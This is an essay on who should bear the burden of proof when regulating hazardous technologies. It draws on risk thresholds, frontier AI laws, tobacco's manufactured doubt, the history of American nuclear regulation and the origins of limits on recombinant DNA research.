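A government that wants to act on public fear of a technology has to decide how much evidence of danger justifies a restriction. The burden of proof determines who must produce the evidence, and the standard of proof determines how strong it must be. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. Criminal courts require much stronger evidence, because most people think it is worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one.

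Regulators can err by restricting something safe, which wastes its benefits, or by permitting something dangerous. Better evidence makes both errors less likely, but with the same evidence, a stricter rule makes regulators less likely to permit something dangerous only by making them more likely to restrict something safe.

### When is a small chance of disaster too large?

Suppose an activity brings a benefit B but has a probability p of causing a disaster with a loss L. Permitting it yields B − pL on average, and forbidding it yields nothing. Forbidding it is therefore better when p is greater than B/L.

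The table applies this rule to a hypothetical technology, first for society as a whole and then for the firm that owns it. The last column shows what each would gain or lose on average if the chance of disaster were 1 percent.

| | Benefit | Loss in a disaster | Threshold | Average result at 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $10 billion | $10 trillion | 0.1% | Loses $90 billion |
| The firm | $2 billion | $50 billion | 4% | Gains $1.5 billion |

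The firm receives a fifth of the benefit but bears only one two-hundredth of the loss, because it can't lose more than the $50 billion it is worth. Its threshold for accepting the risk is therefore forty times society's. The firm and its critics can honestly agree that the chance of the loss is 1 percent and still disagree about whether to go ahead. More research would end the dispute only if it showed the chance was below 0.1 percent or above 4 percent.

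Making the firm liable for all the damage would not make it bear the full loss, because a court cannot collect $10 trillion from a company worth $50 billion. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. For nuclear accidents, American law also caps what the industry has to pay. The firm's managers may care about more than its share price, though, especially if the disaster could kill them too.

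The same arithmetic shows why "more likely than not" is a poor standard for catastrophes. A 50 percent threshold is right only when the loss is twice the benefit, which makes the two errors equally harmful. In the example, the loss is a thousand times the benefit, so a government that waited to act until disaster was more likely than not would tolerate a risk 500 times too high.

In the model, p is a known number, but nobody knows it for a new technology. It takes about 3,000 attempts without a disaster to be 95 percent confident, from experience alone, that an activity goes disastrously wrong less than once in a thousand attempts. No company can release 3,000 similar AI models before asking for permission to release the next one. Critics can't show that the risk is above 0.1 percent either, so whichever side bears the burden of proof will probably lose.

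In the model, the firm also has no reason to count the $8 billion that goes to customers and others, which can make it too cautious. If a disaster would cost only $5 billion and the firm had to pay all of it, society would gain from the activity even if the disaster were certain, but the firm would abandon the activity once the chance of disaster passed 40 percent. Society's figure is also uncertain, because nobody can foresee every use of a new technology.

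Finally, the model measures every loss in dollars and assumes the decision is made only once. A government can lift a ban next year, but it cannot reverse an extinction or recall a virus that has spread worldwide. That is a reason to wait if waiting will bring better evidence. But waiting can also do irreversible harm, for instance to patients who die before a medicine reaches them. And restricting one firm might reduce the risk very little if a rival would take over the work.

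### How astronomers settled the odds for 2024 YR4

The asteroid 2024 YR4 shows how a dispute over probability goes when nobody has a stake in the hazard. Astronomers discovered it with a telescope in Chile on December 27, 2024. A month later, the chance that it would hit the Earth on December 22, 2032 was 1.2 percent. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a group of observatories and orbit specialists set up on the United Nations' recommendation, had already agreed to issue a warning whenever an object more than about 10 metres across had a greater than 1 percent chance of impact, and 2024 YR4 was well above that size.

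According to IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025), the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth peaked at 3.1 percent on February 18, 2025 and fell to 0.004 percent by February 23. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) gives a peak of 2.8 percent, which observations from the Very Large Telescope halved the next day.

This rise and fall in the estimated chance of a hit is normal. If the asteroid's possible positions on the day form a line 100 times as long as the Earth is wide, all equally likely, and the Earth is somewhere on that line, the chance of a hit is about 1 percent. If new observations rule out two thirds of the line but not the part with the Earth on it, the chance rises to 3 percent, although the asteroid's path hasn't changed. If later observations rule out the part with the Earth on it, the chance drops to zero.

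Three centres in the United States and Europe calculated the odds that the asteroid would hit Earth, using observations that telescopes around the world had sent to a shared archive. No company's revenue depended on whether the peak estimate was 2.8 or 3.1 percent, and nobody had hired experts to argue that the asteroid would miss. Astronomers might have gained publicity for their telescopes by prolonging the alarm, but anyone with the data could have caught them. NASA (2026) had put the chance of an impact on the Moon at 4.3 percent before the James Webb telescope's observations of February 2026 settled that question.

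Countries could have agreed on the odds that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth and still disagreed about what to do. Kendal and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that few were likely to oppose collecting information on the asteroid, but that some might have opposed planning to deflect it. The strip of the Earth's surface where it could have landed initially seemed to include part of India. A failed deflection might have moved the point of impact along the strip into another country, which could reasonably have demanded proof that the mission was safe. The dispute about the burden of proof would then have been over the deflection, a human activity, rather than the asteroid.

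### How laws divide the burden

For produced hazards, the law needs a rule for cases that experts can't settle. The four rules below handle these cases in different ways.

| Rule | Who must show what | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| American reactor licence | The applicant, that the reactor will be safe enough | The reactor may not operate |
| American limits on workplace chemicals | The regulator, that workers face a significant risk | The existing limit stays |
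| British offshore safety case | The operator, that it has the risk of a major accident under control | The installation may not operate |
| California's frontier AI law | The developer, that it has a safety framework and follows it | The developer may release the model |

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors before they run. Under its rules, the applicant bears the burden of proof in hearings unless the presiding officer orders otherwise. The applicant must show "reasonable assurance" of safety, but doesn't have to prove that an accident is impossible. Opponents must raise a specific objection and offer some support for it before it can be considered at a hearing.

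American law on workplace chemicals puts the burden of proof on the government. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lowered the limit for benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million of air to 1. The studies showing this link mostly involved far heavier exposure, such as that of Turkish shoemakers who breathed 150 to 650 parts per million. OSHA had no good evidence about the effects of exposure at 10 parts per million. Its policy was to treat no level of a carcinogen as safe unless somebody proved otherwise, so it set the limit as low as industry could manage.

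In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court struck the limit down. Four justices held that "safe" does not mean free of risk, and that OSHA had to find a significant risk before it could set a limit. Three of them added that OSHA had to show it was more likely than not that long-term exposure to 10 parts per million posed such a risk. OSHA didn't need scientific certainty, and a risk could be significant even if it killed only a small fraction of workers. The agency did the missing analysis and adopted the same limit of 1 part per million in 1987, so the burden's main effect was a nine-year delay.

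A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for AI, traces the method to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Britain extended it to offshore oil and gas after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Oil & Gas UK's *Environmental Component of the Safety Case* explains that an operator must submit a safety case before a new installation starts production. Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, the safety case counts as current only once the authorities have accepted it.

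A safety case uses what operators know about their equipment, but it also lets them choose the evidence. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it already assumed the Nimrod was safe.

### What frontier AI laws ask developers to show

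California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without human supervision. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing such risks, and summarise its risk assessments by the day it releases a new model. It must not make materially false statements about these risks, though it may redact trade secrets.

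A frontier developer's published framework resembles a safety case in that the developer writes it, but no authority has to accept it before the model is released. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that no California law sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. A developer that publishes a weak framework and follows it faithfully has probably obeyed the law.

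New York initially went further. Its RAISE Act would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to a summary on JD Supra. The ban would have been difficult for courts to apply because nobody had defined an unreasonable risk. The governor objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and amendments signed in March 2026 brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

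In July 2026, Illinois enacted the first law in the country that requires large AI developers to pay for an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028 and test whether a developer has complied with the law, which is a narrower question than whether its models are safe.

The caution in these laws comes partly from lobbying and partly from uncertainty about the technology. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in useless rules, while those that wait may leave society exposed. It recommends making companies disclose evidence now so that later laws can be better. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey similarly argues that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Both arguments are reasonable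 while the likely harms are small enough to learn from, but they are weaker for a disaster on the scale of the $10 trillion example, because disclosure does not stop a company whose own threshold is 4 percent.

Other proposals would require developers to prove more. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) lists several, all made on the grounds that developers know more about their models than regulators do. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests doing this in stages. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit a case that each run is acceptably safe, and perhaps eventually wait for approval, as companies launching rockets already must.

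California may move in that direction. In November 2026 a state report recommended that the government set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and gain the power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). These recommendations are not yet law.

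A draft federal bill by the AI company Anthropic would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to block a model. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the bill's harm thresholds match California's. Since the government would have to go to court, it would presumably have to show that the model is dangerous, and the release would go ahead if it failed to do so. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, points out that much depends on how the bill assigns the burden of proof and defines an "imminent" risk. Anthropic has not published the full text.

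### The precautionary principle and its critics

Many environmental treaties and laws follow the precautionary principle, under which governments should act against serious threats before the science is settled. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, which contains a weak version, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The threshold rule implies the same thing, since a 0.1 percent chance of disaster is far from certainty. The Wingspread Statement, drafted by scientists, lawyers and activists in Wisconsin in 1998, is stronger and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity that threatens health or the environment.

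The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because every choice carries risks, including forbidding something. A country that closes its reactors as a precaution may burn more coal, which kills people through air pollution and warms the climate. Taken literally, the principle forbids both running the reactors and closing them. Similarly, a cautious government might build a system to deflect asteroids in case one is coming, or refuse to build it in case somebody misuses it, as Sagan and Ostro feared. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others, partly from a belief that nature is benign.

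The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) by limiting the principle to cases where people have no reliable probabilities, the alternatives to caution could realistically end in an unacceptable outcome, and people care little about gains beyond what the cautious choice already gives them. This avoids much of Sunstein's objection, but the last condition is hard to meet for AI, because someone who hopes that AI will cure most cancers cares a great deal about the possible gains.

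Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, argued in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that regulators must apply the principle consistently, to the precaution as well as to the threat. If weak evidence of harm is enough to ban reactors, and there is equally weak evidence that the ban would cause deaths from coal smoke, the regulator should raise the standard of evidence. Sunstein himself accepted a narrower principle for catastrophes, as long as governments also count what the precautions cost and the new risks they create.

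Sunstein's objection succeeds against the strong precautionary principle as a complete guide to policy. It is weaker against the principle as a rule about who must produce evidence, because any legal system needs such a rule. Letting an activity go ahead until someone proves harm also exposes people to risks, and it favours the companies that create those risks.

### Manufactured doubt and impossible proofs

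If critics have to prove harm, a company can protect its sales by keeping the evidence inconclusive. Tobacco is the best-documented example. In December 1953, after experiments in which cigarette tar gave mice tumours, the heads of the largest American cigarette companies met with a public relations firm in New York. The next month they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, telling readers there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and promising to pay for research.

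Cigarette companies knew more about the dangers of smoking than they admitted. In 1958 three scientists from the British tobacco industry toured American tobacco companies and laboratories and reported that nearly everyone they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. In 1969 an executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product". In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the cigarette companies had for decades deceived the public about the health effects of smoking. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway showed in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) that some of the scientists who helped the tobacco industry later cast doubt on acid rain and global warming.

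But a company with money at stake can be right to doubt the evidence of a hazard. In the benzene case, the government's research institute reported that workers at two Ohio factories had developed leukaemia at five times the normal rate, and suggested that their exposure had mostly been below 15 parts per million. Industry representatives pointed to records of much heavier exposure, well over 100 parts per million at one of the factories. The institute's witnesses agreed that the study did not prove a fivefold risk at low levels.

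The tobacco campaign was deceptive because the companies told the public something different from what they believed. Outsiders learned this decades late, mainly through leaked documents and lawsuits. SB 53's ban on false statements and its protection for employees who report dangers could expose similar deception at an AI company sooner, but only if someone inside has noticed the danger and is willing to report it.

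Opponents of a useful technology can exploit uncertainty too, by demanding proof that nobody could supply. OSHA invited companies to show that some level of benzene exposure was safe, but believed no one could demonstrate absolute safety. An official testified that the agency would be "very reluctant" to accept a theoretical argument for a safe level. In practice, the policy required the lowest exposure that industry could achieve, whatever the evidence about the risk.

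An AI developer would face the same difficulty if the law required proof that a model could never help anyone build a weapon. Testers can try only a tiny share of the requests that users might make, and a model may behave differently once it is in use. A regulator can make the burden manageable by stating in advance what level of risk is acceptable and which tests count as evidence. It can guard against manufactured doubt by having someone other than the developer run the tests. IAWN had set a threshold for asteroids before anyone discovered 2024 YR4, and no one had a financial reason to fight over where to set it.

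## How did the promoters of nuclear power influence its safety rules?

For twenty years, the American agency that regulated reactor safety also promoted nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors and made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for making nuclear weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, judge that these tasks proved incompatible in one agency.

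The pressure to build came more from the government than from industry. Officials feared that the Soviet Union would win a "nuclear power race", while utilities saw high costs and no quick profits. Members of Congress threatened to have the government build reactors itself if companies were too slow. The AEC wanted private firms to do the work, so it tried not to discourage them. In 1955 one of its commissioners, Willard Libby, said the great hazard was that unnecessary regulation would kill nuclear power at birth. Stigler's theory starts with an industry that wants something from the state, but here the government had to create the constituency that later lobbied it.

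In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a complex and little-tried design, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported privately that it lacked the information to say the reactor would be safe there. While the application was pending, the AEC's chairman told Congress that he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The agency refused to show the governor of Michigan the experts' report and granted a conditional permit by three votes to one. In 1966 some of the reactor's fuel melted, though little radiation escaped.

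### Who pays for an accident?

Reactor builders thought a disaster was unlikely, but they didn't want to pay for one. Private insurers offered $60 million of cover per reactor, more than any other industry could get. They would not offer much more, because there were too few reactors to spread the risk of a catastrophe. General Electric told Congress in 1957 that it would stop work on a plant in Illinois unless the government provided more insurance.

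Congress responded that year with the Price-Anderson Act. The government promised $500 million on top of the private insurance, and the law capped total liability at the sum of the two. Senator Clinton Anderson wanted a fixed amount to avoid an open-ended commitment to the industry, and he chose $500 million rather arbitrarily. He also used the bill to require public hearings on reactor applications and publication of the expert committee's reports. The AEC disliked both changes but accepted them because it wanted the insurance.

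A 1957 Atomic Energy Commission study, WASH-740, estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. The Price-Anderson Act, passed the same year, guaranteed victims compensation equal to about 8 percent of that damage, and a later Congress would have had to approve anything more.

Today the industry provides the money to compensate victims. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, owners buy $500 million of private insurance for each site, and if an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 participating reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. The pool comes to more than $16 billion. But the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that owners owe no more than $24.7 million per reactor each year, so victims might wait over six years for the full amount. In 2024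 Congress extended the system to the end of 2065.

No American accident has yet used up the first layer of insurance. The worst, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million. Japan's government has put the cost of Fukushima at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion. That figure includes cleaning up the plant itself, which Price-Anderson doesn't cover, but compensation and decontamination outside the plant still come to several times the American pool.

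### The accident study that the AEC did not publish

The insurance law was due to expire in 1967. In 1964 Chet Holifield, a senior member of the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC, asked the agency to update WASH-740 before requesting an extension. In *Containing the Atom*, Walker (1992) used the agency's files to reconstruct what happened next.

Reactors had grown much larger since 1957. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated the effects of an accident in which the fuel melted, every safeguard failed and the building around the reactor had a large hole in it. Their estimates included 45,000 deaths, $17 billion in damage, and contamination over an area the size of Pennsylvania.

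The AEC hoped to balance these figures by showing that such an accident was very unlikely. A contractor examined 1,500 reactor-years of experience but could conclude, with 95 percent confidence, only that the chance was no more than 1 in 500 per reactor-year. Wellock (2021) points out in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that at that upper limit, a fleet of 1,000 reactors would have two major accidents a year. A method that relied more on judgement gave odds between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion. The AEC's staff considered both estimates useless.

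Frightening figures would help opponents of nuclear power, but reassuring ones would suggest that the industry no longer needed special insurance. AEC officials showed the drafts to an industry committee, whose chairman recommended sending Congress only a brief statement. One commissioner, John Palfrey, objected that the AEC would seem to be calling the risk small enough to impose on cities but too large for manufacturers to bear. He lost the argument, and in June 1965 the AEC sent Congress a two-page letter saying that a major accident had become less likely but could do more damage than the 1957 study had estimated. Palfrey later told a critic who asked for the study that no new report existed.

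That spring the AEC and the coal lobby had reached an unwritten understanding that the AEC would stop attacking coal for polluting the air and the coal lobby would stop attacking reactors on safety. Coal companies were campaigning against nuclear subsidies and might otherwise have exposed the accident study's findings. Two small, organised groups could make such a bargain easily, and the public heard less about both dangers as a result. Walker found no proof that they made it with the study in mind.

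Walker concluded that the commitment to nuclear development had compromised regulation. His harsh verdict is more credible because he worked for the agency that inherited the AEC's safety duties. He also thought reactor engineers lost little by not seeing the study, because its methods were not much better than those of 1957.

### Why Congress split the agency

Utilities ordered 4 reactors in 1965 and 31 in 1967. The AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 percent between 1965 and 1970, but its regulatory staff grew by only 50 percent. Meanwhile, the agency moved money from safety research on existing designs to the breeder reactors it hoped to promote. In small-scale tests in 1970 and 1971, about 90 percent of the emergency cooling water ran out through the same break whose losses it was meant to replace. The AEC tried to keep the results quiet while it wrote new rules,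 and even friendly observers complained when the news got out.

The AEC sometimes went against the industry's wishes. It informally barred reactors from city centres, and in 1971, over the industry's protests, it proposed cutting permitted radioactive releases about a hundredfold. Walker and Wellock say the disputes over the AEC's promotional role kept the public from seeing how strict it could be.

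Critics compared the arrangement to a fox guarding a henhouse, while utilities complained that licensing took too long. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, President Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that could license reactors faster. Separating regulation from promotion therefore had support from people who wanted stricter regulation and people who wanted quicker approvals, much like Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers. The law that separated them dates from October 1974 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened the following January, and promotion went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

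### Fukushima

Japan kept the two roles together for much longer. Its safety regulator, NISA, belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 a tsunami cut the electricity to the reactors' cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi. Fuel melted in three reactors, and about 160,000 people had to leave their homes.

The Japanese parliament appointed a ten-member commission on the Fukushima disaster, which held 900 hours of hearings and reported in July 2012. It found that the relationship between the regulator, NISA, and the plant's owner, TEPCO, amounted to regulatory capture (Nuclear Engineering International, *A manmade accident*). It also rejected TEPCO's claim that nobody could have foreseen the disaster, and held that the company and its regulators had deliberately postponed decisions (Common Dreams, *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary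 Panel*, 2012). Both had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power, but the regulators did not require TEPCO to fix the problem.

This is strong evidence that the regulator deferred to the company, but weaker evidence that a separate agency would have acted in time. The NRC had been independent for decades when it reviewed American reactors after Fukushima. In 2012 it ordered every plant to prepare for floods and earthquakes worse than its designers had anticipated. But in 2015 it decided against requiring filters on emergency vents, which the industry had opposed as too expensive. In 2019 it dropped a proposal to require backup equipment to withstand newly calculated floods and earthquakes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026).

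The theory of concentrated interests predicts this sequence of strict orders after an accident and technical concessions once attention fades. But the commissioners who voted for the 2019 rule said the dropped requirements would cost more than they were worth, and they may have been right. The timing alone doesn't show whether the industry had captured the regulator or the regulator had finished weighing the costs and benefits.

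### How a powerful industry lost

In 1962 the AEC predicted that reactors might make up half of American generating capacity by 2000. They now produce about a fifth of the country's electricity. Jessica Lovering and two colleagues estimated in 2016 that reactors completed after Three Mile Island typically cost nearly three times as much to build as earlier ones, excluding interest. New safety rules explain part of the increase, especially where builders had to redo finished work. Poor management and falling productivity on building sites also contributed, and economists disagree about how much each factor mattered.

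The accident at Three Mile Island melted about half of the reactor's core, and some 144,000 people left the area. For the first time, a poll found that more Americans opposed building new plants than supported it. The NRC stopped issuing operating licences for almost a year and then demanded better training, control rooms and evacuation plans. But utilities had stopped ordering new plants in 1978, the year before the accident, and ordered no more until about 2008. Electricity demand had been growing more slowly and borrowing had become expensive, so fear cannot be the only reason they stopped.

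Olson's theory helps to explain why people who live near a planned reactor are easier to organise against it than the general public. They are fairly few, and each has a lot at stake. After 1979 local opponents also gained something close to a veto, because the NRC required evacuation plans drawn up with state and local authorities but could not force those authorities to take part. New York refused to cooperate on the Shoreham plant on Long Island. The utility had spent more than $5 billion on the plant, but eventually handed it to the state for a dollar, and it never operated commercially.

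Cheaper electricity later did more damage to the nuclear industry. Thirteen American reactors closed between 2013 and 2022. The Congressional Research Service attributes seven closures to competition in wholesale electricity markets, three to costly repairs and three to agreements with state regulators. Many utilities also own gas plants or wind farms, so they have less at stake in nuclear power than a company that only builds reactors.

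Owners of existing plants still fought hard, and state action kept 20 reactors open. Ohio approved a subsidy in 2019. Prosecutors then accused the speaker of the state's House of taking about $60 million from the utility FirstEnergy and its allies, and Ohio repealed the subsidy in 2021. FirstEnergy later admitted to the payments.

In Germany, the nuclear industry lost to a political party, the Greens. Opposition to reactors helped create the party, and proportional representation gave it seats in parliament and then a place in government. In 2000, its coalition with the Social Democrats negotiated a gradual phase-out with the utilities. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed the decision within months because of Fukushima. About two weeks after the accident, voters in Baden-Württemberg, which Merkel's party had governed since 1953, brought a Green premier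 to power. The last three German reactors closed in April 2023. The utilities failed to stop the phase-out, but they sued and won about €2.4 billion in compensation.

### Why utilities police one another

Nine months after Three Mile Island, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about it *Hostages of Each Other*, because an accident at one plant could bring new rules and public hostility to every plant.

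Suppose an accident at a nuclear plant would cost its owner $5 billion and each of 39 other utilities $500 million. A $30 million safety measure that reduced the chance of an accident by 0.2 percentage points would be worth only $10 million to the owner, who wouldn't pay for it voluntarily, but another $39 million to the other utilities combined. They therefore have good reason to press the owner to adopt it. The insurance pool strengthens that reason, because every owner must help pay for a large accident at any plant.

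INPO sends teams, including engineers borrowed from other utilities, to inspect and grade each plant about every two years. Chief executives learn their plants' grades at a private meeting in front of their peers. Poor grades can also raise a plant's insurance premiums. There are few enough utilities for this to work, as Olson would expect, and none can easily hide its performance from the others.

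Peer pressure was less effective without the government behind it. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and senior executives left. Across the industry, unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but NRC rules had also changed, and utilities lose revenue whenever a reactor is shut. INPO keeps its plant reports confidential, which encourages utilities to be frank with each other but prevents the public from checking its work. Utilities also would not bear all the harm that an accident caused to people living nearby, so even perfect self-policing would be less strict than the public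 might want.

### The lives that caution can cost

Supporters of nuclear power argue that excessive caution kills people by keeping dirtier power plants open. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data compiled the following estimates of deaths from accidents and air pollution. A large reactor generates about 8 terawatt-hours a year.

| Source of electricity | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
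| Oil | 18.4 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

On these figures, delaying a large reactor by two years leads to about 390 deaths if coal plants fill the gap and about 45 if gas plants do. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented 1.8 million deaths by replacing fossil fuels. Stephen Jarvis and two colleagues estimated in 2022 that Germany's reactor closures after Fukushima cost society between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly because extra air pollution shortened lives.

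The nuclear figure includes Chernobyl and Fukushima but uses a low count of later cancer deaths. Reactors have produced roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours in total, so using a higher projection of 9,000 deaths from Chernobyl raises the rate to about 0.1 deaths per terawatt-hour. Adding an accident that killed 45,000 people, Brookhaven's estimate, would raise it to about 0.6, still well below the rate for gas. It would therefore take many more deaths to make nuclear power as deadly as fossil fuels, although people dread reactors much more.

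Reactors achieved this safety record under strict regulation, so it doesn't show how they would have performed with less, or that regulators should relax any particular rule. Cheaper safety rules would also save lives only if they led companies to build reactors that replace fossil fuels. The US Energy Information Administration expects new nuclear plants opening in 2031 to produce electricity at 8.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 7.7 cents for gas and under 6 cents for onshore wind or solar. A reactor that displaced wind or solar power would save almost no lives.

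### Faster licensing and new customers

Both American parties now want more reactors. The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024, required the NRC to add efficiency to its mission statement and make its reviews timely and predictable. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to overhaul its rules and called for quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050.

In March 2026 the NRC approved a new licensing route for advanced designs and proposed shorter hearings, aiming to complete reviews within 18 months. A 553-page proposal to revise reactor licensing followed in the summer, as Patel (2026) reported in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. In July the agency proposed dropping the rule that plants keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" and relying on fixed limits and exemptions. The NRC says exposure would stay within safe limits. The Union of Concerned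 Scientists, a long-standing critic of the industry, says workers and the public could receive higher doses just to save companies money.

Some of the changes weaken the separation that Congress made in 1974. The White House dismissed a Democratic commissioner and now reviews the NRC's rules before they take effect. The Department of Energy, which promotes nuclear power, authorises some test reactors itself. A rule completed in October lets companies use results from such projects to support commercial applications, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). The companies must still meet the NRC's requirements and explain how the commercial reactor differs from the test one.

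In November the NRC announced that it would narrow the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which had questioned the Detroit reactor in 1956. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the committee will concentrate on novel designs and important safety issues. Its chairman supports the change, and repeated reviews of a familiar design may well waste experts' time. But the accident at Three Mile Island happened in a conventional reactor and began with ordinary equipment failures.

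These concessions did not depend on public inattention, although the theory suggests they would. Presidents announced them openly, when most Americans favoured nuclear power and demand for electricity was rising. In *Summary of Testimony*, Korsnick (2026) told Congress on behalf of the industry's trade association that momentum had "accelerated significantly" since January.

The nuclear industry has gained wealthy new allies in technology companies, which need power for data centers, many of them built for AI. The owner of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which closed in 2019 because it was losing money, plans to restart it by 2028 to power a Microsoft data center. Google is working with the owner of a closed reactor in Iowa that is due to restart in 2029. Technology companies want electricity quickly, so they have their own reason to favor faster licensing. But no permanently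 closed American reactor had restarted by July 2026, and data centers can also use electricity from gas.

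## How have scientists responded to limits on their own hazardous research?

Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission because it both promoted and regulated reactors. American pathogen research kept a similar arrangement for about fifty years longer. The National Institutes of Health pays for much of this research, and until 2026 it also decided which of its own projects needed a special safety review.

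### What researchers stand to lose

When a funder stops a virology project, the head of the laboratory loses the grant, and the students and technicians it paid may lose their jobs. A young researcher who publishes nothing for three years may never get a permanent post. Scientists also value the freedom to choose their own questions, and they expect that stopping their work would deprive the public of knowledge.

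Researchers who study dangerous pathogens are a concentrated interest in Olson's sense, even though they make hardly any profit from the work. They review one another's papers and belong to societies that lobby in Washington, such as the American Society for Microbiology (ASM). Astronomers used similar advantages to win money for telescopes, but they had no dangerous activity of their own to defend.

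Scientists also have an authority that companies lack. Officials need experts to help define which experiments are dangerous, and many of those experts do such experiments for a living. Politicians expect a utility to say its reactors are safe, but a Nobel laureate who warns that a bill will delay a cure seems to be speaking for patients. Scientists have less of this authority when they disagree in public, as they often have over dangerous research.

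### Asilomar and the bills of 1977

The first limits came from the researchers themselves. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, producing recombinant DNA, and some worried that altered bacteria might spread disease. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments. They could not enforce the request, but researchers apparently all complied.

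In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide what should replace the moratorium. They agreed to resume most experiments, with stricter precautions for those estimated to be riskier, and to keep postponing a few. In 1976 NIH made similar rules a condition of its grants.

Asilomar is good evidence that scientists will sometimes restrain themselves before anyone gets hurt, but that restraint required little sacrifice. The moratorium lasted about seven months, the people it affected wrote the terms that followed, and the organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. The scientists also had self-interested reasons for some caution, because a lawyer at the meeting warned of lawsuits and several participants feared that Congress would act if they did not.

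Congress came close to regulating recombinant DNA research by law. The NIH rules did not bind private companies, and in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had temporarily halted the riskier work at Harvard and MIT. In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills, including one from Senator Edward Kennedy that would have put an independent national commission in charge.

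The American Society for Microbiology led the campaign against the strictest bills, with help from universities and other scientific societies. That June, 137 scientists at a conference on nucleic acids signed a letter warning Congress that the bills would hamper research. Four years earlier, participants in the same annual conference had been the first to ask for an inquiry into the risks.

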